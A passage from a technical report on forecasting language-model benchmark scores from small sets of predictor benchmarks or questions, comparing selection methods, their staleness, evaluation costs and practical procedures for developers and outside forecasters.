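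The gain depends on ρ, the correlation between the predicted and actual results on individual questions. Compared with the plain average, AIPW can reduce the variance by a share of up to

**ρ² / (1 + n/N)**

With 50 of 1,000 questions and a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls by up to 24%, but the standard error falls by at most 13%. With a correlation of 0.7, the standard error falls by up to 27%. Single answers are hard to predict this well, so the gains are modest. In the tests, AIPW did about as well as the *tinyBenchmarks* method when old and new models came from the same pool. It also reliably beat the plain average for stronger models, but its advantage was smaller for models further ahead of the reference models.

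### Why two tests on BenchPress data disagree

The evidence on selecting whole benchmarks seems to conflict. Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared their greedy probes with ten random orderings of the benchmarks and found that the greedy sets had clearly lower errors at every size from one to ten. They concluded that the choice of benchmarks matters far more than their number. Smola used an earlier version of the same public table and found no selection method significantly better than random. With five benchmarks, random selection had an R² of 0.120, while selection by explained variance had an R² of −0.085, which is worse than predicting each benchmark's average.

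The two tests differ in almost every respect:

| | Zeng and Papailiopoulos | Smola |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 84 models, 133 benchmarks, 23.3% filled | 83 models, 49 benchmarks, 33.8% filled |
| Prediction method | BenchPress, a low-rank completion | Linear formula based on estimated correlations |
| Measure | Median error in points, with probes counted as zero | R², based on squared errors on unselected benchmarks |
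| Models used to choose the benchmarks | All of them, including those predicted | Nine tenths, with the rest held out |
| Models with no score on the selected benchmarks | Included | Left out |

The size of the table probably explains little. The later version has almost twice as many scores, but they are spread over many more benchmarks. It has about 20 scores per benchmark, compared with 28 in the earlier version, so the correlations are no easier to estimate.

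Using held-out models matters more. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the greedy probes to minimise the same errors they then reported, which gave those probes an advantage over the random sets.

The gaps in the table also favour greedy selection. In this test, a probe helps only if the model already has a public score on it. Five random benchmarks would give the average model 1.2 known scores. If the gaps fell evenly, about a quarter of the models would have none, and BenchPress could not tell them apart from an average model. Popular benchmarks avoid this problem. They also add more zeros to the error calculation. Zeros make up as much as 16% of the errors for five probes that every model has taken, compared with about 4% for five random ones. A developer who runs all five probes on a new model would have five scores however the probes were chosen, so this part of the greedy advantage would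 disappear.

The remaining differences help explain why Smola's figures are so low. The estimated correlations implied that the five benchmarks selected by explained variance would reach an R² of 0.756. But many of those correlations were estimated from only a handful of models, and a method that searches for the strongest correlations tends to pick ones inflated by chance. A few bad predictions caused by this can make R² negative while barely changing a median.

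Smola confirmed that the estimates were the problem by calculating the correlations differently. Using only the models with scores on both benchmarks in a pair, rather than filling the gaps with the EM algorithm, raised R² to 0.301 for explained variance, 0.291 for facility location and 0.230 for random selection. Running the EM algorithm for longer made the predictions worse, which suggests that it was fitting noise. Even with the better estimates, facility location's lead over random selection was not significant (0.062, 95% interval −0.098 to 0.222).

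The results are therefore compatible. Greedy probes summarise the existing table much better than random ones, but nobody has shown that they predict new models' scores better. A direct test would use BenchPress to choose probes from one group of models' scores, run all the probes on another group, and compare the prediction errors with those from random sets of the same size. Until then, a developer still has a practical reason to prefer widely reported probes, because more reference models have scores on them.

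### Why selection pays most for very small sets

Smola found a clear benefit from selection on tables with more reliable correlations, mostly at the smallest sizes. The table below shows how much higher the average R² was with selection by explained variance than with random selection.

| Score matrix | One benchmark | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 0.109 | 0.030 | 0.035 |
| MTEB (text embeddings) | 0.144 | 0.046 | 0.055 |
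| Nine merged leaderboards | 0.230 | 0.030 | 0.022 |
| BenchPress, earlier version | −0.171 | −0.205 | −0.216 |

On the first three, the lead over random selection fell by at least two thirds as the number of selected benchmarks rose from one to five. Facility location's lead declines in the same way on MMLU and MTEB, but on the merged leaderboards it starts at only 0.057, because many weak correlations count for more than a few strong ones when the method picks its first benchmark.

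The low rank of the scores explains the decline. Suppose a single general ability underlies all the tests, and each test has the same correlation r with it. If the remaining noise is independent, the share of the variation in ability that k tests capture is

**k r² / (1 + (k − 1) r²)**

If scores reflect a single common factor, one very good test (r = 0.95 with that factor) captures 90% of its variance, and one ordinary test (r = 0.8) captures 64%. Averaging three such tests raises these shares to 97% and 84%, and averaging five raises them to 98% and 90%. The advantage of careful selection falls from 26 percentage points to about 12 and then 8, because averaging removes much of the noise in ordinary tests. Real scores have more than one factor, but a few randomly chosen tests usually cover the main ones.

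Zeng and Papailiopoulos saw a similar pattern when they chose probes to rank models. For pairs of models at least five points apart, GPQA Diamond alone gave the right order 78.9% of the time. Adding nine more probes raised this to 88.9%, or to 86.2% if all ten had to be cheap. They again measured accuracy on the same scores they had used to select the probes.

Before relying on a selected set, a forecaster can compare the expected and actual R² on held-out models. A gap like the one on BenchPress suggests picking varied, widely reported tests and spending no more effort on the choice.

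### Predicting models released later

Random hold-outs mix old and new models, but a forecaster has to use old models to predict new ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested this kind of forecast on 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and GPT-5.1 in November 2025, each with more than 20 known scores. For each one, they fitted BenchPress only on the 23 to 59 models released before it. They then revealed one, five or ten of the new model's scores, chosen at random, and predicted the rest.

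| Model | Known scores | Median error with 1 revealed | With 5 | With 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all 27 | 34 | 9.20 points | 4.83 points | 2.57 points |
| Grok 3 Beta | 21 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 23 | 10.6 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 14.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 5.7 |

Revealing five scores instead of one yields a real and useful improvement, but much of the further drop in error to 2.57 points comes from counting each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. Grok 3 Beta has 21 known scores, so with ten revealed, its median error is the smallest of the 11 remaining errors. For a model with 34 known scores, the median error over all of them is about the 43rd percentile of the errors on the hidden scores when five are revealed, and the 31st when ten are. The zeros matter less for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 because they have many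 known scores, and their errors with ten revealed were still 4.2 and 5.7 points.

This experiment shows that BenchPress can predict a new model's other scores fairly well from five random ones, but it doesn't test the recommended probes. The test also stops at GPT-5.1, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos wanted to avoid predicting the latest models from almost the whole table.

They also tested whether the age of the reference models matters. They divided all 84 models into thirds by release date and predicted the scores of the newest third, with three scores revealed for each model. Predictions based on the middle third were significantly more accurate than those based on the oldest third. This supports updating the reference models even if the predictor benchmarks stay the same.

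Smola tested the selected benchmarks on later models. The correlations and the choice of five benchmarks used only models from before a cut-off date, and the R² used only later models. The last column gives the average result for facility location when the same models were randomly split into groups of the same sizes.

| Score matrix and cut-off | Old and new models | Facility location | Explained variance | Random benchmarks | Facility location, models divided at random |
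|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Lite, first release | 30, 61 | 0.718 | 0.581 | 0.382 | 0.694 |
| MTEB, March 2026 | 263, 57 | 0.734 | 0.727 | 0.647 | 0.784 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard v2, January 2025 | 2,593, 1,888 | 0.736 | 0.723 | 0.655 | 0.698 |
| Epoch AI's collection, July 2024 | 83, 194 | 0.882 | 0.286 | 0.588 | 0.365 |
| Epoch AI's collection, January 2026 | 194, 83 | 0.441 | 0.719 | 0.410 | 0.408 |

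On the first three, both selection rules still beat random benchmarks, and facility location did about as well on later models as on a random mixture. This is weaker evidence that a selection lasts than it seems, because R² here compares the errors with those from predicting the old models' average, which is easy to beat when new models score much higher. Suppose every new model is about two standard deviations above that average, and the new models differ from each other by only half a standard deviation. A forecast of "two above average" for all of them would have an R² of 0.94 without distinguishing between them.

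Smola therefore also measured the errors against the new models' own average. Facility location still came first on HELM Lite, but its R² fell to 0.371, 0.311 lower than when models were divided at random. Every other method lost a similar amount. On MTEB, facility location's R² by this measure was 0.515. On Epoch AI's collection with a cut-off of January 2025, no method had an R² above zero, and facility location's was −0.963. Selected benchmarks could track the general rise in scores there but not the differences between the new models.

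The results for Epoch AI's collection also change sharply with the cut-off date, partly because some scores are missing. At the July 2024 cut-off, 65 new models had scores on at least one benchmark selected by facility location, but only 12 had scores on any selected by explained variance, so the R² figures in that row describe different sets of models. Each cut-off divides the models in only one way, and Smola does not establish how quickly a selection becomes outdated.

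### Predicting an unfamiliar family

A new model may differ from the old ones because of who trained it, even if it is no stronger. Smola tested this by holding out one family of related models at a time, again with five benchmarks selected by facility location. On MMLU, the average R² was 0.899, which was 0.020 lower than in ordinary cross-validation. The drop was 0.147 on MTEB, 0.106 on Epoch AI's collection and 0.337 on HELM Lite, where random benchmarks did better than selected ones (0.471 against 0.382). On the merged leaderboards, R² rose slightly. The MMLU result probably understates the difficulty of predicting a new family, because fine-tuned models whose names do not reveal their family stayed in the training data.

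The averages cover large differences between model families. On MTEB, the R² was 0.868 for models from Minish Lab but only 0.318 for those from Jina AI. Leaving out a family hardly changed which MTEB benchmarks facility location selected, so a poor selection does not explain the errors. The held-out models had different patterns of strengths from the other families, and no selection based on those families could have accounted for them.

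Having reference models with scores similar to the target's matters more than having ones from the same developer. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed all other models from the target's developer, the effect on BenchPress's error narrowly missed their threshold for significance. Removing every model whose scores correlated with the target's at 0.95 or more made predictions significantly worse. Zhang and colleagues also found that estimates depend on having similar models to learn from. A forecaster should therefore trust a prediction less when no reference model has a similar pattern of probe scores, even if the reference set includes other models from the same developer.

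### How a selection goes stale

Predictor benchmarks lose their value as models approach the maximum score. On a 500-question test such as MATH-500, a model that misses ten questions scores 98% and one that misses five scores 99%. Chance alone gives the first score a standard error of 0.6 points, so the test can barely separate the two models. BenchPress makes this worse by using logits, which stretch differences near the top. A five-question difference that might be luck then influences the forecast as much as the difference between 50% and 67%.

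The strongest models already score near the maximum on MATH-500, one of BenchPress's low-cost probes, and on MMLU, where facility location consistently chose the same subjects, according to the 2026 assessment of Indian foundation models. Both benchmarks remain useful for small or early models but barely distinguish frontier models from one another. There is less evidence that scores on GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and AIME 2026 are near their maximum, so a forecaster should check the newest models' scores before reusing these benchmarks. Of the five probes in the unrestricted set, only Codeforces is sure to avoid this problem, because its rating has no fixed maximum.

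Changes in training can also make a predictor less accurate, even when neither it nor its target is near the maximum score. BenchPress's second factor separates coding and long-context tests from competition mathematics and web search, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite work that relates this factor to how much a model has trained on each kind of task. Suppose reference models gained one point on an agent test for every point on a mathematics test. If developers then change training in a way that adds ten points in mathematics and none on the agent test, a formula fitted to the reference models will overestimate the new agent scores by ten points, and the mathematics scores alone would not reveal the error.

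Publishing a small set of probes gives developers a reason to optimise for it. In the six-test suite used earlier to compare selection rules, tests A, B and C had correlations of 0.9 with each other, and the developer ran only A and D. If special preparation raises the A score by one standard deviation without improving anything else, the forecasts for B and C both rise by about 0.9 standard deviations. With the full suite, the same preparation would have inflated one result out of six. In Smola's contamination test, facility location and explained variance avoided a benchmark with inflated scores, but the test did not cover inflation that begins after the selection.

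Evidence that developers optimise for particular benchmarks is mixed. Fine-tuning on the short *metabench* test raised scores on it much more than on a parallel version, so such optimisation is easy. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found no significant sign that developers had favoured the benchmarks they reported. Those were ordinary public benchmarks, and the incentive to optimise would be stronger if developers, customers or regulators began to rely on the same five probes.

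### What might keep a selection useful

Smola recommends running the full set of benchmarks from time to time and including a few specific ones in every run. Full runs would reveal all three kinds of staleness, because they provide real scores to compare with the forecasts. No study has tested how often they are needed. Models changed so quickly between the two versions of the BenchPress table that a yearly schedule could easily be too slow.

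Zeng and Papailiopoulos advise selecting probes again whenever the table changes. Their experiment with older and newer reference models supports keeping the table up to date. Their August 2026 update shows that the prediction method still works on a larger table, but not whether the original probes were still the best or how much a new selection would have helped.

Rotating the probes would make them harder to optimise for and may reduce accuracy only slightly. On the merged leaderboards, the alternative sets that Smola selected using samples of the training models had few benchmarks in common, but predicted about as well as the original selection. A forecaster could prepare several such sets and choose one only after a model is released. This may work less well on BenchPress, where Smola's estimates were too uncertain to show whether alternative sets are equally good.

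Testing a model on a small random sample of the target benchmark is a cheaper way to check a forecast than a full run. With 50 random questions and a true score near 60%, the standard error is about 7 points, so for a single model the check can catch only a gross error. But if a forecaster draws separate samples for ten new models, the average difference between forecast and sample has a standard error of about 2.2 points from sampling, small enough to reveal a consistent bias of 5 points. The forecaster can also use the sampled answers in the AIPW estimate, which has the best evidence of any method here for models stronger than the references. The check costs much more for agent benchmarks, where 50 tasks can be a third of the test, so it makes sense to save it for models whose forecasts will influence an important decision.

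## How to divide an evaluation budget

An evaluation budget can go toward spot checks on the target benchmark, more reference models, more predictor benchmarks or longer tests. The best choice depends largely on how many new models the forecaster expects to test, because some costs occur once and others recur with every model.

### One-off and recurring costs

A method that selects individual questions, such as PACE, needs every reference model's answers to the whole pool of predictors, so the cost formula has to include those runs as well:

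**total cost = R × (T + P) + N × p**

R is the number of reference models and N is the number of new ones. T is the price of running one model on the target, P is the price of running it on all the candidate predictors, and p is the price of running it on the selected ones. The cost of evaluating the reference models is one-off, while the cost of evaluating new models is recurring. Where public scores exist, T or P can be zero.

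Running the target on every new model would cost N × T, so the forecast pays for itself when

**N = R × (T + P) / (T − p)**

Even if the predictors were free, a forecaster who pays for every reference run would save money only if the new models outnumbered the reference models.

### A break-even example

Song and colleagues list prices per question for Claude Sonnet 4.5. We estimated the totals below by applying those prices to every model, although real prices differ widely between models.

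One run of SWE-bench Verified costs about $595 (500 tasks at $1.19 each). Running 47 reference models, the number in Ruan and colleagues' full fit, would cost about $28,000, and running 12 about $7,100. Using V-optimality to choose 12 models could therefore save about $21,000, if the 2024 result on school mathematics carries over to an agent test.

PACE needs more data per reference model:

| What each reference model takes | Cost per model | Cost for 14 models |
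|---|---|---|
| Four agent benchmarks | $1,272 | $17,800 |
| 19 predictor benchmarks in full | $892 | $12,500 |
| Total | $2,164 | $30,300 |

The predictor figure is probably slightly too high. The paper describes a matrix of 14 models by 44,238 questions, which implies that every model answered every question, but the benchmark sizes in its price list add up to 59,714. The list includes 28,084 questions for MMLU, exactly twice the 14,042 in the MMLU test set, so double counting probably explains most of the gap. Counting MMLU once lowers the one-off total to about $29,100.

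A new model then answers about 100 questions per target, probably for less than $10 in all, and avoids $1,272 of agent runs. The forecaster breaks even after about 24 new models. Other situations give very different answers:

| Situation | One-off cost | New models needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Four targets, all scores paid for | $30,300 | about 24 |
| Four targets, target scores already public | $12,500 | about 10 |
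| SWE-bench Verified only | $20,800 | about 35 |
| GAIA only | $13,400 | about 220 |
| SWE-bench Verified only, if the alternative is running 100 of its tasks | $20,800 | about 180 |

Song and colleagues were in the second situation because they took their target scores from the OpenHands Index. The last row is the fairest comparison for someone interested in a single benchmark. Asgari and colleagues' estimates from 100 real tasks had errors similar to PACE's, and random tasks need no reference models. PACE makes more sense for a developer who tests hundreds of versions, or for someone who can't set up the agent environment.

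A more expensive target brings the break-even point closer to its minimum of R. PaperBench, in which agents replicate 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500 per evaluation, according to Hugging Face. With 14 reference models and the same predictors, the forecaster would break even after about 15 new models. However, Song and colleagues did not test PACE on PaperBench.

These figures also depend on one fit lasting long enough to recover its cost. Adding four newer reference models costs about $8,700, which takes the savings from another seven new models to recover. A forecaster who has to refit often may never save money overall.

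### What each purchase improves

A forecast can be wrong for several reasons, and each calls for a different purchase:

| Source of error | Purchase that reduces it |
|---|---|
| Too few models determine the weights in the formula | More reference models, or more varied ones |
| The target requires an ability that the predictors do not measure | More varied predictor benchmarks |
| Predictor scores are noisy, which also flattens the fitted slope | More questions per benchmark |
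| The reference models' target scores are noisy | Repeated target runs |
| Scores come from different settings | New runs in one set-up |
| The relationship is different for new models | None of the above |

An invented example shows how unequal the purchases can be. Suppose that a formula with four unknowns rests on 12 reference models. Models' true target scores differ from the formula with a standard deviation of 4 points, because each model has its own strengths. Noise in one target run has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and noise in a new model's predictor scores adds 2.4 points to its forecast. For a typical model, the squared error is about

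**4² + (4² + 1.5²) × 4/12 + 2.4² ≈ 28**

which is an error of 5.3 points. The middle part is the average variance of a fitted prediction, which is the variance of the errors times the number of unknowns divided by the number of models. The table shows the effect of each purchase with SWE-bench Verified as the target.

| Purchase | Typical error | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 points | – |
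| Run each reference model on the target twice | 5.2 points | $7,100 once |
| Double the reference models to 24 | 5.0 points | $7,100 once, plus any missing predictor scores |
| Ask four times as many predictor questions | 4.9 points | About $3 per new model |
| Add a predictor that explains half of the models' individual variance | 4.2 points | One more test for every model |

The new predictor helps most because it reduces the largest error. A predictor that good may be hard to find, and the forecaster can't be sure how good it is before running it on the reference models. Adding reference models helps more than the table shows if the new model is stronger than the existing ones.

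Now suppose that a change in training methods moves new models 5 points away from the old formula. The typical error rises to 7.3 points, and is still 7.1 with 24 reference models from the old generation. More data on old models cannot remove the error from this shift. Only target runs on new models can reveal it, so part of the budget has to go to those runs even when the forecasts look accurate.

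The same example shows how to balance reference models against questions. Suppose the squared error from the weights is A/R and the squared error from predictor noise is B/q, where q is the number of questions per new model and c is the price of each. For a fixed budget, the sum of the two is lowest when

**spending on reference runs : spending on questions = √(A × T) : √(B × N × c)**

Here A is 73 (18.25 × 4), and B is 576 if the noise of 2.4 points comes from 100 questions. With 50 new models and questions at one cent each, the ratio of spending on reference runs to spending on questions is about 208 to 17. A forecaster who spends $7,100 on 12 reference runs should spend about $580 on questions, enough for nearly 1,200 per new model. Cutting a cheap test to 100 questions saves little when each reference run costs $595. PACE's small improvement beyond 100 questions suggests that the gain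 from extra questions levels off sooner than this formula implies.

### Developers who compare similar versions

A developer can test every version of a model in the same set-up, so differences in settings add little error. But the versions may be so similar that noise hides the differences between them. Developers often have to choose a training method from experiments on small models, before they can afford to train a large one. Two studies led by the Allen Institute for AI measured how reliable different benchmarks are for this choice. Both used small models' scores to predict how large models would rank on the same benchmark, rather than predicting one benchmark from another.

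*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 25 text collections at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. For each of the 300 pairs of collections, it checked whether the collection that gave the better small model also gave the better 1-billion-parameter model. The share of pairs where this held is called decision accuracy. It was about 80% for models with 150 million parameters, judged by the average of ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Training one of these models takes about 2% as much compute as training a 1-billion-parameter model on the same plan. Eight ways of extrapolating from several model sizes did no better for the same compute.

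The 80% figure includes pairs with large differences, so it is probably too high for a developer choosing between two good options. Some of the errors may also involve pairs that were nearly tied. Scores from 1-billion-parameter runs varied between random seeds, with a standard deviation of up to 2 points for some collections, and Magnusson and colleagues averaged three seeds to decide the winner.

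The amount of compute the small models needed depended heavily on the benchmark. They gave useful rankings on ARC Easy with about 100,000 times less compute than the target models, while BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, was uninformative until they used almost as much compute as the targets. The scoring rule also affected how useful the small models were. A small model may solve almost no programming problems, but the probability it assigns to the correct solution can still show which training data are better. With such measures, decision accuracy was above 80% on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming tests, using 0.01% of the target compute. These measures did not help on two mathematics tests. Ordinary accuracy was usually the better guide once the small models used at least a tenth of the target compute.

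Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, turned these observations into a measure that developers can calculate in advance:

**signal-to-noise ratio = (highest model score − lowest model score) / standard deviation of one model's last few checkpoints**

If a set of models scores between 30 and 36 points, and the last checkpoints of one model (versions saved during training) vary by 0.5 points, the ratio of the 6-point range to that variation is 12. The full calculation first divides both numbers by average scores, which largely cancel.

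The ratio of signal to noise explained 63% of the variation in decision accuracy across benchmarks, while either alone explained little. Noise explained 43% of the variation in the error of scaling-law forecasts for a 13-billion-parameter model. Developers can estimate noise from the last checkpoints of a single training run, because variation between those checkpoints closely tracked variation between random seeds (R² of 0.82) and between orders of the training data (R² of 0.86).

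The most effective change was to score models in bits per byte, which measures how low a probability a model assigns to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. The table shows how well bits per byte and each benchmark's usual score predict the ranking of 1-billion-parameter models from the results of 150-million-parameter ones.

| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
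|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| Average of 30 benchmarks | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77.0% | 83.7% |

However, Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy with the same measure for the small and large models, so the model that wins in bits per byte may not solve more problems. The choice of measure mattered for mathematics in *DataDecide*, where decision accuracy exceeded 80% only when Magnusson and colleagues also judged the large models by the probability they assigned to the right answer.

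Running fewer tests sometimes improved decisions. Using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points compared with using all 57. Heineman and colleagues suggest that low ratios can indicate faulty questions, since ten of the 20 subjects with frequent labelling errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. About seven would be expected by chance, so this is weak evidence. Averaging the scores of several checkpoints raised decision accuracy on the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%, but changed it by less than a point on most individual benchmarks.

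A developer choosing tests to tell similar versions of a model apart therefore needs a different criterion from Smola's, which favors tests that predict the rest of a suite. Neither study covered agent tests or models trained to follow instructions, so a developer of agents would have to measure the ratio again.

### Outside forecasters who rely on shared scores

An outside forecaster can usually afford only a few runs and has to combine them with other people's results. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) describes the largest effort to collect such results in one format. By May 2026 the collection held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The paper estimates that rerunning these evaluations would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting the extra cost of agent tests, reasoning models and repeated runs.

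Shared results can save a forecaster more than clever selection. In the PACE example, using public target scores removes $17,800 of the $30,300 one-off cost. Hugging Face argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all methods of shortening tests combined. It gives no calculation, and using a result twice only halves its cost per use, while short versions of ordinary tests save far more than half. The argument is more plausible for agent tests, which are harder to shorten. Reused scores are also real measurements rather than estimates.

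The savings are smaller if the scores are not comparable. LLaMA 65B has published MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 because the evaluation software differed. For 98% of the collection's results, nobody recorded which service or software ran the model. Model names also need cleaning, because "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" appear separately in the list of most-tested models, with about 600 results each.

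Batzner and colleagues also reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the answers with the published ones. On one benchmark, the same recipe had selected different questions for the two runs. On another, the published answers from the Pythia model were empty and had scored zero, while the new run produced real answers. A formula fitted to those zeros would have reflected a technical fault rather than the model's ability. For agent tests, correcting for the scaffold is hard because its effect depends on the model. On CORE-Bench Hard, the same change of scaffold raised accuracy for one version of Claude Opus and lowered it for another.

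The format helps forecasters deal with these problems. It records whether a developer or an independent party ran each test, and it can store answers to individual questions, which methods such as mRMR and PACE need.

Epoch AI's benchmark data cover far fewer models (277 in the matrix that Smola used). Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that about half of the scores in the BenchPress table come from someone other than the model's developer, and Epoch AI is one of these independent sources. Independent scores reduce the risk of selective reporting, but the forecaster still has to check the evaluation settings.

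### A procedure for each user

A developer who tests many versions could proceed as follows:

1. Name the decision and the smallest difference that would change it. To order two versions correctly 80% of the time when they differ by 1 point, the error in the measured gap needs a standard deviation of 1.2 points or less.
2. Score the last five or more checkpoints of one run, along with several versions that differ in the way the decision concerns. Drop benchmarks on which the versions differ little compared with the noise.
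3. Price the remaining tests for all the versions. At the prices above, running all 19 PACE predictors on 50 versions costs about $44,600, and just three of them (LIFBench, MMLU and LiveCodeBench) account for $32,100 of that.
4. Select tests or questions by their value per dollar, and give every version the same ones.
5. Hold out the newest versions, forecast their scores from the older ones, and run the target in full on a few of them. Compare the errors with those from a random selection of the same price, and keep the careful selection only if it is clearly better.
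6. Use the cheap tests to shorten the list, then run the target in full on the finalists. Hugging Face describes a similar scheme, Flash-HELM, which saves the detailed tests for the top candidates. Running SWE-bench Verified on five finalists costs about $3,000, compared with $29,800 for all 50 versions.
7. Set a date for refitting in advance, and bring it forward if the training data or method changes.

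An outside forecaster needs to spend more effort on the data and less on fine distinctions:

1. State the threshold that matters and how large an error is tolerable in each direction. BenchPress's 90% intervals typically extend more than 13 points either side, so a forecast of 55% can't settle whether a model scores above 60%.
2. Collect shared scores, merge duplicate names, and record the software, the scaffold and who ran each test.
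3. Compare the price of a forecast with that of a direct test. For one new model, SWE-bench Verified costs about $595 in full and $119 for 100 tasks, while 12 new reference runs cost $7,100. Without public reference scores, a direct test is the better choice.
4. Run the new model on a few varied, widely reported tests in one set-up. Then use any remaining money to run the target on reference models of similar strength, aiming for about ten with known scores. Fix the list of tests before seeing any results. Song and colleagues suggest keeping selected questions private until the evaluation, so that developers can't train on them.
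5. Hold out the newest models and compare the forecasts with those from random tests. Also try the simplest forecast, that a new model will match the latest reference model. Run the target in full on at least one new model, in the same set-up as the reference runs.
6. Publish a refitting date with the forecast. No study has established how long a fit lasts, but three months is a cautious starting point. Refit sooner if a new model scores outside the range of the reference models, or if a full run misses the forecast by more than the tolerable error.
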